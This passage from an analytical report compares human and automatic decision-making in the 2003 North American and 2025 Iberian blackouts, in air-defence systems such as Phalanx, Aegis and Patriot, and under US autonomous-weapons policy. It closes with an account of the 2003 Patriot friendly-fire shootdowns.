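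That estimate is uncertain. The task force admitted that no model could predict how long each line would have lasted, because this depends on things like the wind and the height of whatever is below the line. It is also unclear whether FirstEnergy, which had made little use of the previous hour, would have used another 15 minutes well. But operators in Michigan and at the neighbouring utilities still had working alarms, so the extra time would probably have helped them more.

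Fast automatic action also helped to contain the blackout. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime provinces kept their power after splitting from the rest of the grid, because they had enough generation and because automatic load shedding cut demand to match it. No operator could have balanced a newly isolated region in the few seconds available.

### The change to relay settings

NERC later required utilities to check that their distance relays would not trip on heavy load. Mozina gives the test. Engineers assume that the voltage has fallen to 85% of normal and that the current lags the voltage by 30 degrees, and the relay must still tolerate 115% of the line's emergency load. The highest impedance at which it may trip under those conditions is:

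Z = 0.85 × V / (√3 × 1.15 × I)

V is the line's normal voltage, measured between two of its three conductors, and I is its emergency current rating. For a 345-kilovolt line rated at 2,000 amperes, Z is about 74 ohms. If engineers want to cover a fault beyond that reach, they have to find another way to clear it.

The rule leaves less margin than it appears to. Dividing 0.85 by 1.15 gives 0.74, so a relay set exactly at the limit would trip when the impedance fell to 74% of its value at emergency rating and normal voltage. The Sammis–Star line was at about 76% just before it tripped, and its unusually large reactive flow would have brought it even closer to tripping, so a relay that only just met the rule might have disconnected it anyway. Another Ohio line tripped three minutes later with the voltage down to 80%, below the 85% the rule assumes. At that voltage, a relay set at the limit would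 trip at about 108% of the emergency rating.

The reform therefore gives operators more time in a moderate emergency but can't guarantee it in a severe one. Shortening a relay's reach also reduces false trips at the risk that it may miss a remote fault that another relay has failed to clear. Mozina points out that long-reaching zone 3 relays sometimes let utilities avoid installing separate breaker-failure protection at the next substation. By 2004, many regions of the United States and Canada had stopped using zone 3 relays on their highest-voltage lines.

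Better measurement can avoid some of this trade-off. During a power swing, when generators speed up and slow down relative to one another, the impedance moves gradually towards the tripping threshold, whereas a short circuit changes it almost instantly. Many relays therefore have an outer and an inner threshold, and block the trip if the impedance takes more than a set time to pass between them. Tziouvaras notes that differential relays, which compare the current at the two ends of a line, are inherently immune to power swings.

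The danger was known before 2003. Low voltage had also made relays trip wrongly in the western blackouts of 1996. Tziouvaras, who worked for a relay manufacturer, complained that many in the industry had quickly forgotten the lessons.

### Spain and Portugal in 2025

The Iberian blackout came from voltage that was too high, whereas in Ohio the voltage was too low. Voltage on a transmission grid rises when there is more reactive power than the equipment can absorb. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, and generators and shunt reactors can absorb it. Shunt reactors are large coils that operators connect when the voltage is high and disconnect when it is low.

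In the half-hour before the blackout, power on the Iberian grid twice began to oscillate dangerously. PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* reports that operators' countermeasures stopped the oscillations but raised the voltage. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) adds that the voltage was still within operating limits at that stage. The countermeasures had reduced the load on the lines, so the lines produced more surplus reactive power. Operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors during the oscillations because the voltage was then too low.

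The collapse took less than half a minute:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 MW disconnect near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

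The generators had been absorbing reactive power, so each disconnection raised the voltage further and pushed others past the level at which their own protection tripped. Small rooftop solar systems also disconnected. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that Spain lost 25,638 MW and took 16 hours to restore power, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours.

Spain's operators switched the shunt reactors manually. Reconnecting them helped to steady the voltage until 12:32, when about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. ENTSO-E found that the operators couldn't connect the rest in time because of the processing that manual switching required. Manual control was too slow after the first large disconnection of generation, because Spain separated from France 24 seconds later and responding to a single alarm can take 17 to 90 seconds.

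The investigators did not treat this delay as decisive. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, its summary of the findings, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, and most of the others concern automatic equipment or the rules it followed:

- **Renewable plants** absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage was doing. When their output dropped suddenly, they absorbed less and the voltage rose.
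- **Conventional power stations** had to follow voltage-control targets at least 75% of the time, but the rules didn't say how quickly they should respond and set no financial penalty for missing the target. Some stations fell short of the requirement.
- **The permitted voltage** in Spain went up to 435 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt network, against 420 in Portugal. This left only a small margin before generators disconnected.
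- **Protection settings** at many generators broke the applicable requirements or didn't suit the needs of the grid.

If Spain had switched its reactors automatically, it might have avoided the blackout, but the panel doesn't claim that it would have. Faster switching would have left other weaknesses in place, including generators whose settings made them disconnect when the grid most needed them. Assigning blame was outside the panel's remit. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, had an expert on the panel and denied wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the outage also started an argument over Spain's reliance on renewable energy, though the panel's final report described "a perfect storm of multiple factors".

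Automatic load shedding operated in both countries but did not prevent a blackout in either. ENTSO-E attributes this to the nature of the event. The voltage was too high, and disconnecting customers doesn't lower it. Doing so may even have raised the voltage, because it takes load off the lines, and the panel found that lightly loaded lines were part of the problem. The scheme correctly applied its conditions in an emergency it wasn't designed for. The panel recommends updating such schemes to handle rapid voltage changes, and says the technology for its recommendations already exists.

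### Too slow, uninformed or badly set

In a blackout, an operator may be too slow or lack information, or a machine may correctly apply a bad setting. A useful test is whether an instant response from the operator would have changed the outcome.

In Ohio it would have made little difference for most of the hour. FirstEnergy's operators answered their neighbour's first call promptly but wrongly. They needed working alarms, a wall map and a habit of checking when several callers reported the same trouble. Tziouvaras found that operators also failed to detect the weakening grid in the blackouts that hit Italy, Sweden and Denmark within weeks of the American one, though for different reasons.

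Better information doesn't help operators who have too little time to act. Mozina describes a collapse in Memphis that followed a short circuit that relays were slow to clear. Air-conditioning motors stalled during the voltage dip and then drew large amounts of reactive power, which kept the voltage down. The city lost 1,100 MW of load in under 15 seconds. Only automatic equipment could have responded in time, either there or in the last 24 seconds in Spain.

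Settings are harder to judge, because event records show the relay operating as designed. The zone 3 relays in Ohio and Michigan met their specifications, and so did the frequency relays that shed load in Cleveland five minutes late. In Spain, the fault lay partly in the requirements and partly in generators that didn't comply with them. The remedy is to change the setting or the quantity the machine measures.

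Requiring an operator's approval would have been a poor remedy for the zone 3 trips. On 14 August the requests would have gone to operators who already had more calls than they could handle, and FirstEnergy's operators didn't know which of their lines were in service. A relay set to trip on short circuits but not on heavy load gives operators time to deal with an overload.

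## How do missile and rocket defences divide the seconds between people and machines?

A utility can give its operators more time by changing a relay setting, but air-defence crews cannot slow an incoming rocket, so they make most of their decisions before an attack. They choose the area to defend, the features that mark a threat and the directions in which the weapon must not fire. During an attack, some crews approve each shot and others supervise a weapon that fires by itself. The choice depends mainly on how many seconds they have and how easily they could mistake a friendly aircraft for the target.

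### How much time one mortar round leaves

A mortar round follows a path that a computer can predict from a few radar measurements. If it lands at the height it started from, and ignoring air resistance, its flight time is:

t = √(2R tan θ / g)

R is the distance to the target, θ is the launch angle and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. A round fired at 45 degrees from 5 kilometres away takes about 32 seconds to arrive. The defenders lose some of that time to detection and tracking at the start, and some to the flight of their own shell or missile at the end. In the table below, the flight time comes from the formula, and the other figures are illustrative assumptions that don't describe any real weapon.

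| Step | Gun | Interceptor missile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flight of the mortar round | 32 s | 32 s |
| Radar detects the round | −3 s | −3 s |
| Computer tracks it and predicts the impact point | −4 s | −4 s |
| Weapon aims or prepares to launch | −2 s | −1 s |
| Shell or interceptor flies to the round | −2 s | −10 s |
| Safety margin before impact | −3 s | −5 s |
| **Left for a decision** | **18 s** | **9 s** |

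The gun leaves twice as much time before it has to fire, because its shells only have to reach an incoming round that is already close. An interceptor missile has to launch sooner because it meets the round further out.

A flatter path removes most of this time. A round fired from the same place at 20 degrees arrives in 19 seconds, which leaves the gun's crew 5 seconds. The missile's crew would have to start the launch 4 seconds before the computer finished predicting the impact point.

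An operator already on watch has time to act in some of these gaps. By the fastest figures in Stanton and Baber's review of alarm handling, an operator takes about 3 seconds to notice a signal, choose between two responses and press a button. That is long enough to approve an expected target, but not to look for evidence that the machine is wrong. The full 17-second sequence, which includes a search for the cause, would fit only within the gun's 18 seconds.

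An operator who approves targets one at a time falls behind when several arrive close together. Suppose that rounds appear 2 seconds apart and the operator needs 3 seconds for each. The first approval comes 3 seconds after the machine's request, the second after 4 and the *n*th after *n* + 2. With 5 seconds available, the fourth approval and all later ones are too late. With 9 seconds, the eighth is the first to be too late. The operator can avoid the backlog by approving a whole group together or by switching to an automatic mode.

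The horizon usually limits how much warning a ship gets. A radar *h*₁ metres above the water can detect a missile flying at *h*₂ metres from about 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres away, or about 25 kilometres for illustrative heights of 16 and 4 metres. A missile just below the speed of sound covers that distance in about 80 seconds, and one at three times the speed of sound takes about 24 seconds.

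### What the operators do

The table compares the ship and land versions of the Phalanx gun with three missile systems. The last column describes what each system can do, though crews don't always use it that way.

| System | What people set beforehand | Operator's usual part in an attack | Automatic mode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phalanx on ships | Firing sectors; speed and course of a threat | Orders the gun to fire | Gun fires at any track that fits the criteria |
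| Phalanx on land | Defended area; blocked sectors | Certifies the target | Gun can run the whole sequence |
| Iron Dome | Areas worth protecting | Confirms a launch or can stop it | Computer selects the rockets and launches |
| Aegis | If-then rules for each kind of threat | Approves the launch | System goes from detection to launch |
| Patriot | Defended sites; identification rules | Orders shots at aircraft | System engages ballistic missiles |

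**Phalanx** has its own radars, which follow both the target and the stream of shells so that the gun can correct its aim. In manual mode it finds and tracks a target, then waits for the operator to fire. In automatic mode it fires without the operator's approval, and the operator can only stop it. The ship's version doesn't check by radio whether a target is friendly, so the crew has to keep friendly aircraft out of its reach or order it to hold fire.

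Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, predicts where each rocket will land and does not intercept those heading for open ground. People decide in advance which areas are worth an interceptor, and the machine applies those decisions to each rocket. Public accounts differ on whether a soldier confirms each launch or only has a chance to stop it, and the answer may well depend on the size of the salvo.

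**Aegis**, the US Navy's main system for defending ships with missiles, gives its crew the most detailed control in advance. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a naval officer's paper for the US Naval War College, explains that operators program it with if-then rules called "doctrine statements". A rule can refer to a radar track's position, altitude, speed and course, how close it will pass to the ship, and its reply to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio exchange by which an aircraft shows that it is friendly. For example, a rule might tell Aegis to engage any object that is heading for the ship below 50 metres at twice the speed of sound and gives no friendly reply. Crews obtain details of likely threats before a deployment, and should update the rules when the ship moves to another region.

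With suitable rules loaded, Aegis can detect a target and launch a missile without anyone's approval, but the Navy normally includes a deliberate stop before launch. The keyed Fire Inhibit Switch can also disable the launchers altogether. Montgomery found two reasons for this caution in interviews with operators. Officers regard the decision to use lethal force as the captain's responsibility. They also distrust the system, partly because they don't fully understand how the rules interact, and partly because weather and coastlines can make radar show false objects or miss real ones.

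Montgomery thinks this caution is becoming more dangerous as anti-ship missiles get faster. Her paper opens with an invented scene in which missiles flying at three times the speed of sound hit an American destroyer. The crew had set Aegis to wait for permission, and sounded the alarm with less than 5 seconds left. A fictional attack can't show how often approval would come too late. By the horizon calculation above, such a missile could be visible for 24 seconds, so the crew in the story may have lost most of its time before anyone raised the alarm, and earlier detection might have helped as much as an automatic launch.

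The captain's approval can compensate for bad radar data only if the captain has information from another source, such as a flight schedule or a radio call.

With **Patriot**, the US Army's air-defence missile, a person decides whether to fire at aircraft, using the computer's recommendations. In the automatic mode for ballistic missiles, it fires unless the operator stops it, and the operator may have only a few seconds to do so. Montgomery notes that the Army and Navy considered building a single system in the late 1960s. They instead built two very similar systems, with different training and habits.

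Commanders can also change the firing rules for many crews at once. American forces use three levels. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. Moving from free to tight makes false actions less likely and missed actions more likely, as a less sensitive setting does on a relay. A commander can make the change in minutes when friendly aircraft are due to return, whereas a utility may leave a relay setting unchanged for years.

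### How the counter-rocket gun avoids friendly aircraft

The land version of Phalanx often protects bases where helicopters and transport planes take off and land all day. The main safeguard against firing on them is a check of the target's path. A mortar round in free flight follows a ballistic arc, which an aircraft under power rarely does for long, and a few radar measurements are enough to show where the round will land. The computer can reject anything that isn't on such an arc or won't land in the defended area.

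This test doesn't help if a helicopter flies between the gun and a real mortar round, because the gun could have the right target and still hit the helicopter. Crews guard against this by blocking the gun from firing in certain directions and linking it to other radars and IFF equipment that show where friendly aircraft are. In Kenney's account, the operator who certifies the target is the last check. The operator is probably most useful for checking whether anything friendly is in the way, since the computer is better at recognising the round.

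The shells also self-destruct in the air after a short flight, so the ones that miss don't fall on the base or the surrounding town.

Anti-ship missiles are harder to tell from aircraft than ballistic missiles are, because they can fly level and turn as aircraft do. This helps explain why Aegis crews insist on approving launches while Patriot crews accept an automatic mode against ballistic missiles. Identifying a target by its flight path can still fail when the computer misclassifies a track, as it did before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

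### Interceptions and errors

The published record is mostly claims by the forces that operate these weapons. The US Army has credited the land-based gun with more than a hundred interceptions of rockets and mortar rounds, and has reported no friendly aircraft lost to it. The Israeli military usually puts Iron Dome's success rate at about 90%. That rate covers only the rockets the system tried to intercept, not those its computer filtered out. Some outside analysts have disputed the figure, but the raw data needed to settle the matter are not public.

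The known errors include some by machines acting alone and some by people who gave the order:

- In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The captain authorised the launch because his crew took the airliner for a fighter descending to attack, although the ship's own data showed it climbing.
- In 1991 a Phalanx gun in automatic mode on the frigate USS Jarrett fired at a cloud of decoy foil from the battleship USS Missouri, and several rounds hit the Missouri.
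- In 1996 a Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American plane that was towing a practice target. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire too early. Both aircrew survived.
- In 2018 Iron Dome launched about 20 interceptors at machine-gun fire from Gaza. The Israeli military blamed settings that were too sensitive.

The deadliest error on the list followed a captain's decision, so human approval doesn't prevent every false action. But four cases can't show whether automatic or approved shots go wrong more often. Comparing them would require the number of engagements in each mode and the number of times an operator rightly refused to fire. North American grid operators have similar data for relays, because NERC counts both correct operations and misoperations. Armies publish nothing comparable for air defence.

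The Iron Dome error resembles relay misoperations caused by bad settings. The machine applied its criteria, but they were wrong for the situation. The error wasted expensive interceptors but apparently hurt nobody, because Iron Dome fired them over open country at something that wasn't an aircraft.

### The American rule on supervised weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A weapon is "operator-supervised" if people can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An operator can therefore approve a whole flight of enemy aircraft at once without making the weapon autonomous.

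Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military puts them into service. The officials are the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the under secretary for policy and a third under secretary, who differs between the two stages. The directive waives this review for supervised weapons that defend against "time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapon must be for local defence of a staffed installation or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft, and it must select "materiel targets", meaning equipment and not people.

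The directive doesn't list the weapons that qualify. Phalanx and its land version seem to fit easily. The automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot may fit too, though both systems can defend a much larger area than the word "local" suggests. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes falls under the rules for autonomous weapons, so the Navy's habit of approving each Aegis launch doesn't change which rules apply to the system.

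Exempt weapons still have to meet most of the directive's other requirements:

- Designers must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force.
- The military must test the hardware and software under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and test later changes as well.
- The weapon must complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator.
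- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off.
- The services must certify the operators' training, and lawyers must review the weapon.
- Officials should record why the weapon qualifies for the exemption, once before formal development and again before it enters service.
- Commanders may not use it outside the exempt purposes without specific approval.

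These rules set no minimum time for supervision. A crew may have time to stop a gun after its first burst or cancel the next interceptor, but no real chance to prevent the first shot. This would probably still qualify as supervision under the directive, which requires only that people can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. But if an automatic weapon has misidentified an aircraft, the first shot may do that damage.

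The exemption in the 2012 version of the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* has a similar purpose but different wording, allowing supervised weapons to select targets "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". Neither version clearly rules out targeting a crewed aircraft, which is equipment with people inside. The 2012 text covered the defence of staffed installations and onboard defence of staffed platforms. The 2023 text also covers networked defence, where the weapon can be some distance from what it protects.

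The 2023 revision also exempts supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. This exemption doesn't require a time-critical or saturation attack, and no crew's life depends on it, so it is harder to justify by arguing that people would die while the weapon waited for human approval.

### The Pentagon's reading and the critics'

The Pentagon presents its directive on autonomous weapons as a demanding process, and Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) that it doesn't prohibit any particular system. The department describes the senior review as an addition to the testing and oversight that every weapon goes through. Outside experts interviewed for another Breaking Defense article thought the longer 2023 text made the process clearer without adding major new limits. Klare (2023) was more critical in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*,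 writing that the changes seemed designed to get such weapons into service more easily.

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objects that the directive doesn't define an "appropriate level" of human judgement or specify who decides it. It also criticises a provision that lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Its main concern is weapons that target people, and it concedes that the exception for local defence "may be legitimate". But it wrongly describes the exempt weapons as semi-autonomous. They can choose their own targets, so the exemption gives up more human control than this description suggests.

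Critics could also object that the exemption saves no time during an attack, because the senior review takes place before development and before a weapon enters service. An incoming rocket is a good reason not to require approval for each shot, but not to skip a review years earlier. If anything, a weapon that will fire without approval needs a more careful review beforehand. A better defence of the exemption is that guns like Phalanx have been in service for decades, and that testing and legal review still apply. This is more convincing for an established gun than for a new design that uses AI to recognise targets.

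The practical effect of the senior review is hard to judge. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review. In 2023, an official declined to discuss individual systems.

### Changes in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Senator Ruben Gallego's office quotes the memorandum as aiming, among other things, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by mid-November, so the 2023 text is probably still in force.

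Gallego (2026), a Democrat from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of revising its autonomous weapons policy quickly. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports his warning that weaker safeguards and reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm. The risk is real for air defence, where testing is one of the few chances to find a bad identification rule before the system applies it to a friendly aircraft. It isn't yet known whether the revision will weaken that testing.

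Congress may put some of the safeguards into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that a Senate committee's draft defence bill would legally require the 2023 review process. It would also spell out what human judgement involves, including operator supervision, a way to stop the weapon and records of how it selected targets. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. In mid-November the two chambers still had to negotiate and pass a final bill, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

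The Senate draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Records of near misses would help crews to find faulty rules before anyone died. If the database also recorded successful engagements, it would give air defence something like NERC's count of relay operations. Liang points out that the draft relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check these weapons, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

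On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a separate memorandum on weapons against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that it tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a weapon, and that legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information they need. The memorandum doesn't change the rules on when crews may fire. Slow approval of a new weapon can leave soldiers undefended for months, so it is reasonable to count delay as a risk. But 10 days is still far longer than the seconds in an engagement, and reviewers can use that time to check the rules that the weapon will later apply on its own.

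## What went wrong with the Patriot batteries in 2003?

In the first two weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. An American F-16 also fired on a Patriot battery. The Patriot system had classified both of the aircraft it shot down as missiles, but people also played a part in the launches. A crew fired at the Tornado, and an order from a command centre led to the launch against the F/A-18, though the officer who gave it may not have meant to fire.

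| | RAF Tornado | Navy F/A-18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Date (local time) | 23 March 2003 | 2 April 2003 |
| Classified as | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile |
| What led to the launch | The battery's crew fired | An order from the command centre |
| Firing mode | Not officially stated | Probably automatic |
| Time to decide | About one minute | Unknown, probably seconds |

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon and reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, explains that the batteries' job was to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

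### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared on the radar screen, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an IFF challenge by radio and got no reply. The crew launched a missile, which hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, soon after the aircraft began its descent, and killed the pilot, Kevin Main, and the navigator, David Williams. This account comes from the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF's Board of Inquiry.

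Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes the troops as acting on the computer's recommendation. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, the officer with authority to fire had no other information to go on.

The Ministry of Defence doesn't state the firing mode. Its description best fits semi-automatic mode, in which Patriot fires only on an operator's order. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, suggests in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automatic mode was common at the time. But the automatic mode he describes in the F/A-18 case was for ballistic missiles, so a battery using it may still have needed an operator to fire at an anti-radiation missile.

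### One minute or three?

The Board of Inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The Cove repeats this figure, but also puts three minutes between the computer's classification of the Tornado and the aircraft's destruction. Both figures can be right, because the three minutes include a repeated IFF challenge and the interceptor's flight.

The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004) places the Tornado about 16 miles from the battery when the missile hit it. At an illustrative average speed of a kilometre a second, an interceptor would cover that distance in about 26 seconds. Subtracting that and a minute for the decision from The Cove's three minutes leaves about a minute and a half for tracking and identification. One minute is the better estimate of how long the crew had, because the Board had witness statements from both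 countries and The Cove gives no source for its figure.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives a much shorter time of less than 10 seconds. He was discussing ballistic missiles, though, and the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The figure might be the time the crew took to decide rather than the time available.

The one-minute deadline probably resulted from the misclassification too. The Times calls the 16 miles "one minute's flying time", which implies a speed of 960 miles an hour, well above the speed of sound and very unlikely for an aircraft coming in to land. At 480 miles an hour the Tornado would have needed two minutes, and since it wasn't attacking anyone, the Patriot crew had no real deadline.

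A crew already on watch could have used a minute to look for a mistake, but this crew had very little information to check.

### Why nothing corrected the mistake

The Board listed eight contributory factors, of which the first was the computer's classification criteria. These covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado's flight path met the criteria as the aircraft began to descend. The Board thought the criteria should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq. According to The Times, Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground forces during the war.

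A reply to the IFF challenge would have prevented the shot. The battery could send an encrypted challenge, called Mode 4, but the Tornado's transponder didn't answer it. The ground crew had tested the transponder before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no fault. Yet the Board found no firm evidence that the transponder had answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely cause of the transponder's failure was a loss of power, which didn't always trigger the cockpit warning. The RAF had a procedure for returning without IFF, but the airmen could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed.

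All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes, which the Board counted as another contributory factor. It is hard to know how much loading them would have helped, because a power failure could have disabled both modes.

The crew also couldn't easily ask anyone else, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The Board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The Cove points out that the other Tornado in the pair had a working transponder, which would have been a useful clue.

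The rules of engagement added little protection. According to The Cove, the battery was under the "weapons tight" rule, but the computer's classification identified the Tornado as hostile, so applying the rule repeated the computer's mistake.

The airmen returned at the published speed and height, but the planners who wrote those procedures hadn't allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries. BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006) reports that the coroner at the 2006 inquest criticised the placing of the battery so close to a busy flight path. He called the deaths "entirely avoidable" and blamed "glaring failures", according to the Irish Examiner's *British airman's death 'entirely avoidable'*.

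### What a delay would have done

The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats and included little on Iraq's weapons or on recognising false alarms. The Board concluded that if the crew had delayed firing, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

A slower decision would probably have been better here, because the radar was still collecting evidence. On a power line, by contrast, a person's delay lets a fault do more damage. The Board didn't say how long the crew needed to wait. If the flight path had changed after the minute was up, waiting for the change would have meant accepting a hit from what the crew believed was a missile.

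The crew couldn't know that waiting was safe, but even a substantial risk of attack doesn't always justify firing immediately. As an invented example, suppose that losing the battery would be as bad as losing an aircraft, that waiting would certainly let a real missile through, and that if the target was an aircraft, waiting would reveal the mistake four times out of five. Waiting would then be the better choice unless the chance of a real missile was above 44%.

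US Central Command, which ran the war, reached a narrower conclusion than the British inquiry. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command's investigation attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. It found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent, and nobody was disciplined. The Ministry of Defence agreed that the crew had followed the rules but also faulted the rules. Ivor Caplin, a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame (Caplin, 2004).

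The British explanation is more convincing, because transponders will sometimes fail and a safe system has to allow for that. McCarthy (2013), in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, analyses the shootdown with an accident model developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson. In her model, accidents usually happen when a controller, human or automatic, has a wrong picture of what it is controlling, which can occur even when every component works. The transponder was the only part known to be broken. The computer applied its criteria as written, and the crew acted as the Army had trained them to.

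### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot battery

On 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The F-16 fired at the battery and damaged its radar, but AP reported no American casualties. According to the Defense Science Board, the battery was mistaken for an enemy missile system.

The F-16 fired an American anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery. A day earlier, the other Patriot crew had thought they were under attack from the same kind of weapon.

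CBS News later counted the incident as a failure by Patriot to tell friend from enemy. A radar lock doesn't prove the crew was about to fire, but a pilot who waits to find out may not have time to escape. Like the Patriot crew, the pilot had a threatening signal and little time to check it, and made the same kind of mistake, though no automatic system chose the target.

### The F/A-18

Nathan White, a Navy pilot, had said that avoiding Patriot missiles was one of his top concerns, according to UPI (2003). On 2 April he was flying back to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk when a Patriot battery near Karbala misidentified his F/A-18 as an Iraqi ballistic missile.

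The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account. The battery reported a missile to the command centre, which labelled the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front line, detected the plane and took it for a missile aimed at itself and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre then ordered two missiles launched.

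The crews and the command centre seem to have treated the second report as independent confirmation. It was weaker evidence than that, because both batteries used the same kind of radar and software, so the same fault could have misled them both.

Hawley's 2017 account explains the order differently. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready, so the order in effect required prior human consent. Commanders apparently wanted a second look before each shot.

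The command centre's tactical director then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The director either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure.

If this is right, the safeguard failed because the same action prepared the weapon and authorised it to fire. A person had to act before the weapon could fire, but didn't realise that the action would authorise it to do so. A separate command to fire would have avoided this mistake, though the director might still have given that command after two batteries had reported a missile.

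In both accounts, an order from the command centre led to the launch, but they differ on whether the director meant to fire. Hawley's account is more detailed, and he had read documents from the official inquiries. But he wrote it 14 years later and sympathised with the crews, so the director's intention remains uncertain.

The accounts also differ on what the radar detected. Central Command found that the batteries had mistaken the plane for a missile. Hawley wrote the same in his 2007 report, but in his 2017 account he attributed the track to radar interference and wrote that nothing was there. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor searched for a missile with its own radar seeker and found the F/A-18 instead. If the 2017 account is right, a working transponder on the F/A-18 might not have helped, because the false track was separate from the aircraft. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter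 had accompanied a Patriot battery during the war, found evidence that friendly aircraft had appeared on Patriot radars as incoming missiles, which fits Central Command's version better.

It is also unclear how long the director had to decide. According to Central Command, reports arrived seconds apart. Patriot crews generally have very little time to respond to ballistic missiles.

Patriot operators can also abort an interceptor in flight. An Army board decided that the director had enough evidence to do so, and recommended a formal reprimand. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. Central Command later said that no disciplinary action was warranted, although NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation also found breaches of standard launch procedures.

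### Three shortfalls

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. It counted eight of the nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The Board warned that the data on the friendly-fire incidents were often too poor to establish exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls.

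One problem was identification friend or foe (IFF). Its Mode 4 had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had found enough support to fix it. A transponder failure was therefore foreseeable, and the rules for Patriot should have allowed for it.

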